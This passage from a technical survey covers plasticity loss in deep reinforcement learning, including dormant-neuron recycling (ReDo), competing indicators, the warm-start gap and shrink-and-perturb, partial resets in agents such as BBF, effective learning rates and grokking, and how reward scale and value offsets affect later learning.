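The last step, setting the outgoing weights to zero, protects what the network has already learned. Suppose a dormant neuron has an activation of 0.02 and an outgoing weight of 0.5, so it adds 0.01 to a neuron in the next layer. New incoming weights might raise its activation to 1. If the outgoing weight stayed at 0.5, the neuron would then add 0.5 of noise. With an outgoing weight of zero, it adds nothing, and the only change is the loss of the original 0.01. At a dormancy threshold of zero, the recycled neurons had zero activation on the measured data, so the network's output on that data stays exactly the same.

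The recycled neuron can still learn even though its outgoing weights start at zero. The gradient of an outgoing weight depends on the neuron's activation, which is no longer zero, so the next update can change that weight. Once the weight is nonzero, gradients also reach the incoming weights. When Sokar and colleagues tried random outgoing weights instead, the agents did worse.

They tested ReDo on 17 Atari games, with replay ratios of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. DQN's performance collapsed as the replay ratio rose, but DQN with ReDo benefited from the extra updates. The pattern was similar with a larger network, with targets built from three steps of reward and with DrQ. When every agent made the same total number of updates, DQN with ReDo performed almost as well at a replay ratio of 1 as at 0.25, with a quarter of the experience. At a replay ratio of 1, ReDo also beat weight decay and periodic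 resets of a single layer.

ReDo did not improve SAC on four simulated robot tasks, though weight decay and full resets mostly made it worse. Sokar and colleagues suspect that the network was already larger than these tasks required. When they halved its width on one task, ReDo raised the average return from 3,964 to 4,472. The spread between runs was larger than this gain, so the result is only weak support for their explanation.

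ReDo's success on Atari doesn't prove that dormancy held the agents back. As a control, Sokar and colleagues recycled randomly chosen neurons, or the most active ones, and performance collapsed, which shows that dormant neurons are the safe ones to replace. Their results with wider networks are harder to explain by a simple shortage of working neurons. A DQN four times as wide had about the same percentage of dormant neurons, and so about four times as many working ones, yet it performed only slightly better. ReDo at the normal width performed much better than the wider network. Part of its benefit may come from the steady supply of fresh weights, whatever the old neurons were doing.

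### Rival indicators

Researchers have proposed several measurements to explain plasticity loss, including dormancy, the weight norm (the overall size of a network's weights) and the feature rank (roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's outputs vary). A network whose features all rise and fall together has a low feature rank, however many neurons it has.

Lyle and colleagues tested these explanations in 2023 on 128 DQN agents. The agents played simple games built from labelled pictures, where choosing the right class earned a reward. The researchers measured each network's plasticity at intervals with their random-target probe. If one of the indicators were the cause, it should have correlated with plasticity in the same direction on all tasks, but none did. The number of dead units, weight norm, feature rank and weight rank each correlated positively with plasticity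 in one set of tasks and negatively in another. For weight norm, the direction depended on which pictures the agents saw, and for dead units, it depended on how the game gave out rewards. Most of the correlations were weak.

This rules out each indicator as a general explanation, but it doesn't show that dead units are harmless. Their effect could be real in one network and hidden by other problems in another. The same group took this view in 2024, describing several independent mechanisms of plasticity loss, so that preventing one doesn't prevent the others.

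Changing an indicator directly is a stronger test than correlating it with plasticity loss. In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) did this for feature rank. They trained networks on 1,280 pictures of digits, repeatedly shuffling the labels, and added a penalty that kept the feature rank high. The networks still lost plasticity. By swapping the type of unit in the same task, they also found cases where changes in dormancy, weight norm or update size did not match changes in the network's ability to learn.

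Later work has found further counterexamples to weight norm as an indicator of plasticity loss. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) studied agents that improve by selection among varied copies instead of by gradient descent. With one method, the weights grew to between ten and a hundred times their original size on most of the tasks, with no loss of plasticity. Selection acts on the agent's choices regardless of the size of its weights, so this is weak evidence about networks trained by gradient descent. In *Load Balancing Neurons*, Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026) used gradient descent to train networks on a sequence of image classes. The networks with the most dormant neurons had the smallest weights. Weight decay shrinks all weights, and dormant neurons get no gradient to counteract this.

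Lewandowski and colleagues propose that plasticity loss comes from a loss of curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the network's error changes as its weights change. On four sets of image tasks, the number of directions in weight space with appreciable curvature at the start of each new task fell whenever plasticity did. In 2023, Lyle and colleagues had instead pointed to sharpness, the curvature in the most curved direction. When they gave already-trained networks random targets to learn, the error fell slowly and unevenly instead of settling early at a high level, so the networks seemed slow to improve rather than stuck.

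Neither result establishes a cause. Lewandowski and colleagues don't know why networks lose curved directions, and something else could be reducing both curvature and plasticity. Curvature is also hard to monitor. Measuring it fully in a network with a million weights involves a million-by-million matrix, so they approximated the matrix from the gradients of a sample of the data. They also needed data from the next task, which someone watching a run may not have.

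### Plasticity loss without a replay buffer

The agents in most of these experiments repeatedly train on old data, whereas on-policy agents learn from data their current policy has just collected. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO, a common on-policy algorithm, with a buffer of only 1,024 steps and three passes over each batch of experience. If such an agent loses plasticity, frequent replay of its earliest experience can't be the reason.

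The study's main task was to collect blue jewels and avoid red ones in a grid maze. Training ran for ten rounds, and the task changed after each one. One version scrambled the positions in the agent's view, another replaced the mazes with 100 new ones, and a third added new mazes to the old ones. As a baseline, another agent started each round with fresh weights.

When the view was scrambled or the mazes replaced, the agent that kept its weights did clearly worse than the baseline. The result with replaced mazes is more surprising, because the new mazes came from the same distribution as the old ones and earlier practice should have helped. When new mazes were added to the old ones, earlier practice did help on the training mazes, but the agent did worse on mazes it had never seen.

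Juliani and Ash then compared the networks' internal measurements with their change in reward. Networks with larger weights or more dead units tended to lose more reward. When they entered five measurements into one statistical model, however, the sizes of the weights and gradients helped to predict reward in training, but the number of dead units no longer did. The number of dead units was the only useful predictor of reward on unseen mazes. Juliani and Ash do not claim that dead units or large weights cause the loss of reward.

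ReDo reduced the damage, but it was the weakest of the five weight-based remedies that worked. When mazes accumulated, it did worse than no remedy, apparently because it kept less of what the agent had learned. Plasticity injection had helped Double DQN on Atari, but it did worse than no remedy in all three versions of this task. The best remedies kept the weights of all neurons, dormant or not, close to their starting range.

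Dormancy also occurs in on-policy agents. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, the share of dormant units in PPO rose over successive tasks wherever the network used ReLUs, and ReDo kept it near zero. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the network used tanh units, and almost none were dormant. However, large shifts in the network's inputs saturated these units, which the dormancy score can't detect.

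### Measuring gradients instead of activity

A tanh unit squashes its total into the range from −1 to 1. If the total is 3, the output is 0.995, but the slope of the curve there is only 0.01, so very little gradient reaches the unit's weights. If another unit's total is 0.01, its output is 0.01 and the slope is almost 1, so it can learn quickly. A dormancy score would mark the second unit for recycling, not the first.

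Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, therefore keep the form of the score but replace activity with gradient size:

gradient score = neuron's mean gradient size / average of this value across the layer

They prove that in a plain ReLU network, a neuron with zero activity also has a zero gradient, so this score detects every completely silent neuron. Recycling neurons by either score worked about equally well in a test on such a network.

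The two scores diverge in more modern designs. Many networks add the outputs of several branches together before the next unit, which hides what each branch contributed. Normalisation layers rescale the signals, so a neuron's activity after normalisation depends partly on its neighbours. Liu and colleagues tested both scores on a robot-control network with branches and layer normalisation. ReDo missed many neurons with small gradients and recycled others with large ones. That comparison favours their own gradient-based score by construction, but recycling by gradient also improved the agents' returns on four difficult tasks, while ReDo did poorly. With sigmoid or tanh units, ReDo sometimes made SAC perform worse than it did without recycling.

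A neuron may also have a small gradient because it has already learned something useful and needs little further change. Liu and colleagues checked for this by deleting the neurons their score flagged. Performance barely changed, so few of those neurons can have been doing important work. The researchers also followed 1,000 flagged neurons through later training, and none recovered. These tests used a few robot tasks with about four runs each, and the group has not yet tried the score on large transformers, the type of network behind language models.

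*PRIME* (2026), a study of agents that control groups of drones, scores neurons by both activity and gradient, because a quiet neuron with a large gradient may be becoming useful.

### Reading a dormancy count during training

In a plain ReLU network, a score of zero means the neuron is not learning from the data in the batch. Counting these neurons takes little compute, and the result is fairly stable. Sokar and colleagues got nearly the same percentages with batches of 32 and 1,024 samples. If the count rises between two checkpoints of the same network, more of its neurons have stopped learning.

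A high count of dead units still doesn't mean the agent has failed. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, describes five agents that learned to play Pong at expert level with only 3 to 8 of 64 units alive in their first trained layer. The earlier layers had random weights that never changed. These agents learned slowly, taking at least 8.9 times as many steps as an ordinary agent to reach an average score of zero. Most units were off for every screen because most of a Pong screen is a bright, unchanging background, which kept the layer's inputs far from zero and made them vary little.

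When Norton subtracted the average screen from each picture in Pong, 59 to 63 units stayed alive. All the agents then reached a training score of 18 within 5 million steps, which none had managed in 50 million on the original screens. In Breakout, the subtraction produced a similar gain in live units, but average scores did not clearly improve. The subtraction also changed the overall size of the inputs, so even in Pong the extra live units may not fully explain the faster learning.

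A low count of dormant units doesn't guarantee a healthy network either. A ReLU that is on for every input acts as a linear unit, but it gets a healthy dormancy score because its activity is high. Robine and colleagues instead track the firing rate, the share of inputs for which a unit is on, which reveals units stuck on or off. On a long series of tasks with pairs of image classes, ReDo removed most of the silent units but left many units firing on 75% to 95% of inputs, and accuracy was lower than with the other remedies they tried. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) also reports both dormant and always-on units.

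Recycling can even leave more units dormant. When Robine and colleagues added classes from CIFAR-100 a few at a time, a network with ReDo ended with 62% of its units dormant, compared with 50% without it, and was less accurate. This network had branches and normalisation, which Liu and colleagues blame for misleading scores. Liu and colleagues had found that ReDo helped a plain network on the same kind of task.

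Robine and colleagues also provide some of the better evidence that unit activity itself matters. During training, they shifted each unit's threshold, but not its weights, so that it fired on about half of its inputs. Accuracy rose on both image benchmarks. On six Atari games, the method scored highest in four and tied for highest in two; the comparison agents included one with layer normalisation alone. The Atari experiment did not test learning on a new task, so the scores do not necessarily reflect better plasticity.

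Researchers can test whether a rising count of dormant neurons matters in a particular run by intervening and checking whether learning improves. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with resets in *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In a very large network for robot control, dormancy rose and gradients shrank late in training. Resetting the network greatly improved its performance, so its weights had been holding it back. A second network of the same size, with most of its connections randomly removed before training, showed neither symptom and did not benefit from resetting.

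ReDo with a threshold of zero allows a gentler version of the test. Like plasticity injection, it leaves the network's outputs unchanged, at least on the measured data, so we can compare a copy of the run whose silent neurons have been recycled with an untouched one. If the recycled copy learns no faster, the network may still have a kind of plasticity loss that the dormancy score misses, or the problem may lie outside the network, in the data or the exploration.

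## Restarting from old weights, and shrink-and-perturb

Recycling leaves a network's active neurons unchanged, but their weights can also make later learning worse. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) showed this in ordinary image classification, without rewards, moving targets or a change of task. A company that collects new data every day could save a lot of computation with a warm start, which means continuing to train yesterday's model instead of training a new one from random weights. But in the paper's experiments, the warm-started model was usually less accurate on unseen data than one trained from scratch.

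### The warm-start gap

Ash and Adams split a set of labelled pictures at random into two equal halves. They trained a network on one half until it stopped improving, then continued training it on both halves together. For comparison, they trained a fresh network on both halves from the start. They tried an 18-layer ResNet (a standard image network), a plain three-layer network and logistic regression, which is a linear model. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The optimiser was either Adam or stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the gradient without Adam's rescaling. These are some of the accuracies on held-out pictures:

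| Model and optimiser | Pictures | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, Adam | CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet, SGD | CIFAR-10 | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet, Adam | CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet, Adam | SVHN | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Three-layer network, Adam | SVHN | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Logistic regression, Adam | CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 33.3% |

With Adam, the ResNet scored 70.5% after training on half of CIFAR-10. Adding the other half raised its score by 3.9 points, but a fresh network trained on all the data scored 7.5 points above the original 70.5%, so the warm-started network got only about half the benefit of the extra images. Yet when Ash and Adams gave each stage 350 passes through the data, the warm-started and fresh ResNets both reached the maximum training accuracy.

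Klein and colleagues' definition of plasticity loss covers this gap because it compares errors over the whole data distribution, not just the training examples. Here the network fits all its training data but generalises worse, whereas the used networks in the dormant-neuron experiments struggled to fit their new targets at all.

The early data were a random half of the pictures the network saw later, so they were not misleading in the way that Achille and colleagues' blurred pictures were. Even a few passes through that half were enough to lower the final accuracy. The gap was larger when the first portion of data was smaller. It also grew over time when Ash and Adams added the pictures 1,000 at a time and trained to convergence after each addition. They cleared the Adam optimiser's stored averages at every round, so leftover optimiser state can't explain the gap.

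Restarting from old weights hardly hurt logistic regression. Its error surface is convex, with no separate valleys where training could settle, so the starting point matters little. A deep network can fit the same pictures in many ways, and Ash and Adams suggest that the first round of training may rule out the simpler solutions that would generalise best.

### Ordinary fixes that did not close it

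A higher learning rate or smaller batches might help the network escape a poor solution. Ash and Adams tried all combinations of three learning rates and four batch sizes, and let the settings differ between the two rounds. Some warm-started ResNets matched fresh ones, but they took about as long to train. Their final weights correlated little with their starting weights, so they had apparently caught up by discarding most of what they learned in the first round.

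Regularisation raised some scores but didn't close the gap between warm-started and fresh networks. With the strongest L2 penalty, the warm-started ResNet reached 63.9% on CIFAR-10. This beat a fresh network without the penalty, but a fresh network with the same penalty reached 72.7%. Ash and Adams also tried adversarial training, which adds images altered to fool the network, and a penalty on overconfident predictions. The fresh network stayed ahead at every strength they tested.

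These experiments used no data augmentation and mostly kept the learning rate fixed, so the accuracies are well below what a carefully tuned ResNet can reach. Later work found the gap under other training schedules, but the remedies that worked sometimes differed. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) repeated the test with 100 passes on half the data and 100 on all of it. In most of its small networks, L2 penalties made the warm-started model outperform the fresh one. They gave no advantage in VGG-16, a much larger network.

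### Shrinking the weights and adding new ones

Ash and Adams' own remedy, shrink-and-perturb, changes every weight once, just before training on the new data begins:

new weight = λ × old weight + γ × fresh random weight

The shrink factor λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weight to keep, and the noise scale γ sets how much of a newly initialised network to add. Setting λ = 1 and γ = 0 gives an ordinary warm start, while λ = 0 and γ = 1 gives a full reset. For an old weight of 0.8, a fresh weight of −0.5, λ = 0.6 and γ = 0.01, the new weight is 0.48 − 0.005 = 0.475. Ash and Adams first write the added term as Gaussian noise, but in practice they use a scaled fresh network, because initialisation schemes give different kinds of weights different spreads. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) states the rule in this second form.

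When CIFAR-10 images arrived 1,000 at a time, a ResNet with λ = 0.6 and a noise scale of 0.01 was as accurate as one retrained from scratch at every round, and it trained much faster. Smaller values of λ gave higher accuracy than retraining from scratch and still saved time, though the saving shrank as λ fell. Shrink-and-perturb also closed the gap with retraining from scratch outside image classification, in a recurrent network that classified film reviews.

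Ash and Adams then changed the task between rounds, training a ResNet on one set of images and then on varying fractions of another. The earlier training often helped when the second set was small and hurt when it was large, but they could not easily predict the size at which it would start to hurt. With λ = 0.3 and a noise scale of 0.0001, shrink-and-perturb did at least as well as both keeping the old weights and starting afresh.

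Other networks have benefited less. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* reports that shrink-and-perturb worked well on VGG-16, sometimes beating a fresh start, but brought only marginal gains in smaller models. The best shrink factor λ also varies. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) copies a small trained language model into a larger one, then shrinks the copied weights and adds noise to bring the new units into use. The best values of λ were typically between 0.2 and 0.4, lower than the 0.6 that sufficed for the ResNet. With λ close to 1, the small model's solution dominated the larger network.

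### Why shrinking keeps the prediction but restores the gradient

A classifier produces a raw score, or logit, for each class and converts the logits into probabilities. In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, multiplying all the weights by a λ between 0 and 1 multiplies the logits by λ^L, because each layer adds a factor of λ. The order of the logits doesn't change, so the network picks the same class as before, but with less confidence.

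In this example, which uses invented numbers, a three-layer network chooses between two classes. Halving all its weights multiplies the logits by ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8. If the right class's logit leads by 4 on a picture the network has already learned, shrinking reduces that lead to 0.5. The error signal is one minus the probability of the right class, and it determines the size of the picture's gradient with respect to the logits. The table also includes a new picture that the network gets badly wrong.

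| Picture | Lead of the right class | Probability of the right class | Error signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, before shrinking | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Learned, after shrinking | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.378 |
| New, before shrinking | −4 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| New, after shrinking | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.622 |

Before shrinking, the new picture's error signal is about 55 times as large as the learned picture's, and afterwards it is only 1.6 times as large. The network can again learn from both pictures, much as a fresh network would.

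The gradient that reaches a weight also passes through the other two layers. Their weights have halved too, which divides the gradient by four. The learned picture's gradient therefore rises about fivefold instead of 21-fold, and the new picture's falls to about a sixth. The factor of four applies to both pictures, so it doesn't change the ratio between their gradients.

Ash and Adams measured such an imbalance in a ResNet on CIFAR-10. After a warm start, gradients from the new half of the data were much larger than those from the old half, and shrink-and-perturb brought them closer together. They consider this balancing the key to closing the gap. Their proof that shrinking preserves a network's prediction doesn't strictly cover this ResNet, because it uses batch normalisation, a layer that rescales signals using averages over a batch. In practice, only extreme shrinking damaged its accuracy.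 A three-layer network with biases also tolerated shrinking until λ fell below 0.6.

In a network without biases, shrinking alone preserves the prediction and leaves every ReLU on or off for the same inputs, so a dead unit stays dead. Adding fresh random weights as noise can change which inputs turn a unit on and make units that had become alike differ again. At a noise scale of 0.01, the change is probably too small to revive many dead units. Still, Ash and Adams found that adding noise after shrinking sped up training and often improved accuracy.

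Adding noise without shrinking the weights was a poor substitute for shrink-and-perturb. In one comparison, a fresh network reached 55.2% in 34 minutes, and a plain warm start reached 50.8% in under 14. Adding a little noise to the warm start raised it to 52.9% in 16.5 minutes. Adding enough noise to reach 54.4% increased the training time to 165 minutes, presumably because the noise destroyed much of what the network had learned.

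### Partial resets in reinforcement learning

An agent with a replay buffer has a similar problem to the company with daily data, because it keeps training on a growing collection. Researchers have used partial resets mainly to help such agents learn more from limited experience. Nikishin and colleagues had already shown that resets let an agent keep learning at very high replay ratios. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier*, D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues built agents that rely on resets and trained them with about ten times as many updates as usual.

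D'Oro and colleagues argue that every update uses up some of a network's ability to learn and generalise, and that at a high replay ratio this ability runs out before the agent has collected enough data. They therefore tie resets to the number of updates instead of the number of environment steps, so an agent that makes more updates per step also resets more often.

Their version of soft actor-critic for robot control, SR-SAC, resets all the weights. *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024) used it as a baseline at 32 updates per step. Sony's implementation (2024) resets the networks and their optimisers every 2.56 million updates by default, which is every 80,000 steps at 32 updates per step. At one update per step, a million-step run would end before the first reset, which fits the earlier finding that resets did not help SAC at that rate.

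Fully resetting every layer had hurt SPR, but the Atari agent SR-SPR fully resets only its later layers. It applies shrink-and-perturb to its early, image-processing layers, moving each weight 20% of the way towards a fresh random value. For example, a weight of 0.8 with a fresh value of −0.5 becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.54.

Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, moved the early layers 50% of the way, which would turn the same weight into 0.15. Their agent, BBF, also has a deeper and wider network. On Atari 100k, where 1 is the human score, the interquartile means were:

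| Agent | Early layers | Later layers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | no resets | no resets | 0.337 |
| SR-SPR | 20% towards random | full reset | 0.631 |
| BBF | 50% towards random | full reset | 1.045 |

BBF makes eight updates per step and resets every 40,000 updates, so it gets only 5,000 new steps of experience between resets. Schwarzer and colleagues adapted the training targets to this cycle. After each reset, the agent builds its targets from ten steps of reward, which helps it learn quickly. Over the next 10,000 updates, it reduces the number of steps to three, which allows more accurate final values. Over the same period, it raises the discount factor from 0.97 to 0.997, giving delayed rewards more weight.

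The table can't show how much the resets contributed because so much else changed, so Schwarzer and colleagues removed BBF's components one at a time. Performance fell without resets, and it also fell when they went back to moving the early layers only 20% of the way toward random weights. The stronger perturbation also helped on 29 Atari games they had not used while designing the agent, so its benefit did not come merely from tuning to the benchmark. They suggest that larger networks need more regularisation because these networks fit their training targets faster. SR-SPR's performance collapsed when they enlarged its network without other changes, whereas BBF's improved up to about four times the standard width.

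These agents use much more randomness than Ash and Adams did. The fresh component is 20% or 50% instead of 1%, and the later layers are fully random. The agents lose their learned behaviour and depend on the replay buffer to relearn it. The buffer was much less complete in the long Atari runs where shrink-and-perturb gave no significant benefit. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues note that it held only 4 million of the 200 million frames, perhaps too few for a fast recovery.

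The advantage from resets can be temporary. At two updates per step, SR-SPR's lead over SPR had faded by one million steps, ten times the training length they were tuned for. BBF stayed ahead of both. These scores show that partial resets make heavy training productive, but they do not directly measure restored plasticity because none compares an agent with a fresh network on the same data.

### The effective learning rate and grokking

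In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation of the warm-start gap. A network can often fit new data by recombining its existing features while barely changing them. Features suited to the early data then persist, even if better ones exist. Lyle and colleagues compare this to grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples but begins to answer new ones correctly only after much more training on the same examples. The features that must be replaced come from random initial weights in grokking, and from earlier training after a warm start.

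How far an update changes the features depends on the size of the weights as well as the learning rate. In a network with normalisation layers, doubling the weights may leave the output the same, so what matters is their direction. A step of fixed length turns a long vector of weights less than a short one. For Adam, the effective learning rate is therefore:

effective learning rate = learning rate / size of the weights

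With SGD, the effective learning rate is divided by the square of the weights' size, because larger weights also reduce the gradient. If the weights double in size during training, the effective rate halves with Adam and falls to a quarter with SGD. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies unchecked weight growth as a reason reinforcement learning agents are hard to scale up.

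Lyle and colleagues tested the idea on addition modulo 117, in which sums wrap around to zero at 117. They trained small transformers on a fifth of the 13,689 possible pairs. Almost all the networks learned the training pairs within about 1,000 steps, but whether they learned the other pairs depended on the effective learning rate. Raising the rate could trigger grokking even after several hundred thousand steps at a rate too low to produce it. In one comparison, raising it to 0.01 changed the features and led to grokking, while raising it to 0.001 did neither.

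Changing the features was not always enough. When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalisation to the transformer, a high effective learning rate alone no longer produced grokking. The new layers made the inputs to the attention mechanism too large, and the network generalised only after a penalty reduced those inputs. A network can also replace one poor set of features with another.

For image classifiers, they rescaled the weights to their original size during training, raised the learning rate when more data arrived, and then lowered it gradually. They call this re-warming. The networks trained for 70 passes on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10, then 70 on all of it. With re-warming, final accuracy was the same whichever fraction came first. Raising the learning rate without controlling the size of the weights worked less well. Those networks made updates of similar size in the second stage,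 but their features changed less.

A statistical test that detects a sudden shift in the training error could trigger the re-warming schedule, which would be useful in a run where nobody knows in advance when the task will change.

### Two readings of the same remedy

The effective learning rate explains part of why shrink-and-perturb works. In layers where the size of the weights doesn't affect the output, shrinking the weights to 0.6 of their size raises the effective rate by a factor of 1.7 with Adam and 2.8 with SGD. This happens even where shrinking has little effect on confidence. Lyle and colleagues say shrink-and-perturb makes it easier to escape the solution that earlier training settled around, but they leave the weights where they are and take larger steps instead.

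The two accounts differ on what has to change. Ash and Adams emphasise the imbalance between old and new gradients, but applying their method to only the last layer did no better than a plain warm start, even though this should have reduced the network's overconfidence without altering the features. Lyle and colleagues similarly found that cutting the last layer's learning rate to a tenth made no noticeable difference to the warm-start gap, as long as the earlier layers' rates stayed the same. Both results suggest that the important changes are in the features. Re-warming also closed the gap without first shrinking the network's confidence, although keeping the weights from growing may have already limited the imbalance.

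Shrink-and-perturb's time savings are better documented than those of re-warming the learning rate. Ash and Adams found that higher learning rates could close the gap only by giving up the speed of a warm start. Lyle and colleagues showed on CIFAR-10 that re-warming restores accuracy after a full second round of training, but not that it reaches that accuracy sooner.

In reinforcement learning, raising the learning rate can also make value estimates unstable. Lyle and colleagues first tried repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate in Rainbow, an Atari agent, at a low replay ratio of one update for every four steps. The agent recovered from each increase faster than it did from resets, and usually finished with a higher score. But lowering the learning rate once over the whole run did about as well as repeated cycles. At this replay ratio, the gain seems to have come from spending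 enough time at suitable learning rates rather than from repeatedly restoring plasticity.

At a high replay ratio, cycling the learning rate helped DQN in several games but was unstable in others, including Seaquest. Lyle and colleagues then stopped after ten cycles and kept the learning rate low for the rest of the run. Both DQN and Rainbow improved greatly over agents with a constant rate or endless cycling, especially in Seaquest and Krull, where cycling had been unstable. An agent's data and targets change most early in training, so high learning rates are most useful then, while later training benefits from smaller, more precise updates.

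## What a large reward does to learning other tasks

Most of the experiments so far increased a task's influence by adding updates. A developer can also do this by raising the task's reward, say from 1 point per success to 10. The effect on other tasks depends on the algorithm. An agent with a value function has to predict larger numbers. If several tasks share a policy, the task with the larger reward has a stronger effect on the shared weights. In GRPO, the extra reward usually cancels out before it affects the weights.

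### Large value targets

The DQN agents that Lyle and colleagues studied in 2023 lost plasticity even in a simple picture-naming game. With 1 point per correct answer and γ = 0.99, the discounted total for an agent that always answers correctly is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The right answer is worth 100 and a wrong one 99, because a mistake loses one point and the next picture offers another chance. The network has to output about 99 for every picture and every action, and the right choice depends only on the extra 1 for the correct answer. If each correct answer earned 10 points, the shared part would be 990.

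Lyle and colleagues argued in 2024 that this growing offset had caused the trouble, rather than the fact that the targets were changing. Raising γ makes the offset larger, but it also makes the agent rely more on its own estimates, so it can't separate the two explanations. They therefore left out reinforcement learning altogether and trained networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, using the same kind of sine targets as in their plasticity probe plus a constant b:

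target = sin(100,000 × output of a random network) + b

Each network first trained with the offset b set to 0, 8, 16 or 32. It then trained on new targets, based on another random network, with b either unchanged or reset to zero. Networks with a larger b in the first stage had a higher final error in the second. This happened even when b stayed the same, so the higher error did not come only from having to unlearn the old offset.

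The networks produced the offset by changing their features. One direction in feature space took almost the same value for every picture, and the last layer turned it into the offset. Without layer normalisation, the strength of the strongest direction (the largest singular value of the features) rose from roughly 10³ for targets averaging 0 to 10⁸ for targets averaging 100. In principle, the constant that the last layer adds to the output could have stored the offset harmlessly, but it did not grow steadily with b.

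A small invented example shows why this slows learning. Suppose a network has two features, with values (1, 1) for one picture and (1, −1) for another. The first feature carries the offset, and the second differs between the pictures. With squared error and a suitable learning rate, gradient descent can fit the last layer's two weights in one step. Now suppose the first feature grows to 100 for both pictures. The error then curves 100² = 10,000 times as sharply along the first weight as along the second. The learning rate has to fall about 10,000-fold to keep the first weight from overshooting, and at that rate the second weight needs about 6,900 steps to halve its error. Adam would solve this example by giving each weight its own step size, but it helps less when many features share the offset.

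Layer normalisation reduced the damage in these experiments without removing it, because the shared direction still dwarfed the others.

Large targets with no offset did not make later targets harder to learn. Lyle and colleagues tested this by scaling up the part of the target that varied from picture to picture while keeping the average at zero. This suggests that a reward available in nearly every situation is riskier than a rare one of the same size, because the frequent reward raises all the values together.

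Small rewards can cause problems too. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *ANS*, multiplied the rewards of small actor-critic agents on simulated robot tasks by various constants. A factor of 0.5 tended to leave more ReLU units inactive than larger factors did. They suggest that smaller targets push a unit's output towards zero, where it can get stuck. Factors of 5 or 10 usually did no harm and sometimes helped, while much larger ones could prevent the agents from converging. They rescaled the value estimates before passing them to the policy, so these effects came from the value network. But each agent learned only one task, so the results don't show how reward size affects learning a later task.

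### Predicting values as categories

One way to handle large values is the two-hot method, which trains the network to assign a probability to each of a set of possible values, such as the integers from −40 to 40, instead of outputting a single number. A target of 5.3 becomes a probability of 0.7 on 5 and 0.3 on 6, which gives a weighted average of 5.3. Training uses cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. To predict 32 instead of 0, the network moves its probability to a different value, so none of its outputs has to be large.

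Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, compared two-hot, squared error and HL-Gauss, which spreads the probability over about six neighbouring values in a bell shape. They used the same kind of sine targets, but trained a single network on offsets of 0, 8, 16, 24 and then 32. At each offset, it had 5,000 updates to fit targets from a new random network. With squared error, the network gradually lost its ability to fit new targets quickly. With either classification loss, it reached about the same error at every offset, and HL-Gauss did better than two-hot.

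Here the offset grew along with the number of earlier tasks, so this experiment alone can't show which one caused the damage. The earlier test with fixed offsets separates the two, because all of its networks had the same amount of training. The classification losses also had an advantage that a real agent may lack, since their categories covered −40 to 40 and every target fell in that range. A developer who multiplies the rewards by ten has to widen the range as well.

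In full agents, classification helps for several reasons. Across 60 Atari games, DQN scored higher with HL-Gauss than with squared error, but lower with two-hot, even though two-hot had coped well with large offsets. When Farebrother and colleagues switched off the random repetition of actions that normally makes these games unpredictable, HL-Gauss and squared error did about equally well. The advantage also mostly disappeared when agents learned from recorded play and estimated the value of the fixed policy that had produced it, instead of a policy that kept improving. Noise and changing targets therefore seem to matter more in Atari than large values do, though the categories in those runs only covered values from −10 to 10.

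Classification can cause its own plasticity problem. When Lyle and colleagues tried two-hot in the picture game, it appeared to eliminate plasticity loss at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0, where there is no offset, the network's category predictions became so confident that its loss jumped when a new task began. Mixing a little uniform probability into the targets reduced this effect.

### Two tasks that share a weight

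Policies have no value targets to fit, but tasks that share a policy can still interfere with each other. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) worked this out exactly for a tiny problem. An agent meets two situations equally often and has two actions. Action 1 earns 1 point in situation 1, action 2 earns 1 point in situation 2, and the other pairings earn nothing.

The policy has three weights. θ₁ applies only in situation 1 and θ₂ only in situation 2, while θ₃ is a general preference for action 1 over action 2. Let σ be the function that turns any number into a probability, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The success rates in the two situations are:

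J1 = σ(θ₁ + θ₃)

J2 = σ(θ₂ − θ₃)

Raising θ₃ helps in situation 1 and hurts in situation 2. The slope of σ at a probability J is J(1 − J), so the gradients of the two success rates are:

gradient of J1 = J1(1 − J1) × (1, 0, 1)

gradient of J2 = J2(1 − J2) × (0, 1, −1)

The dot product of the two directions is 1×0 + 0×1 + 1×(−1) = −1, and each has length √2. The cosine of the angle between them is −1/(√2 × √2) = −1/2, so the angle is 120 degrees, whatever the agent has learned so far. This cosine measures interference between the tasks. Zero would mean that learning one task doesn't affect the other, and a positive value would mean that it helps.

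An agent trained on both tasks follows the sum of the two gradients. The speed at which J1 changes is the product of its own gradient with this sum, and likewise for J2:

dJ1/dt = 2·J1²(1 − J1)² − J1(1 − J1)·J2(1 − J2)

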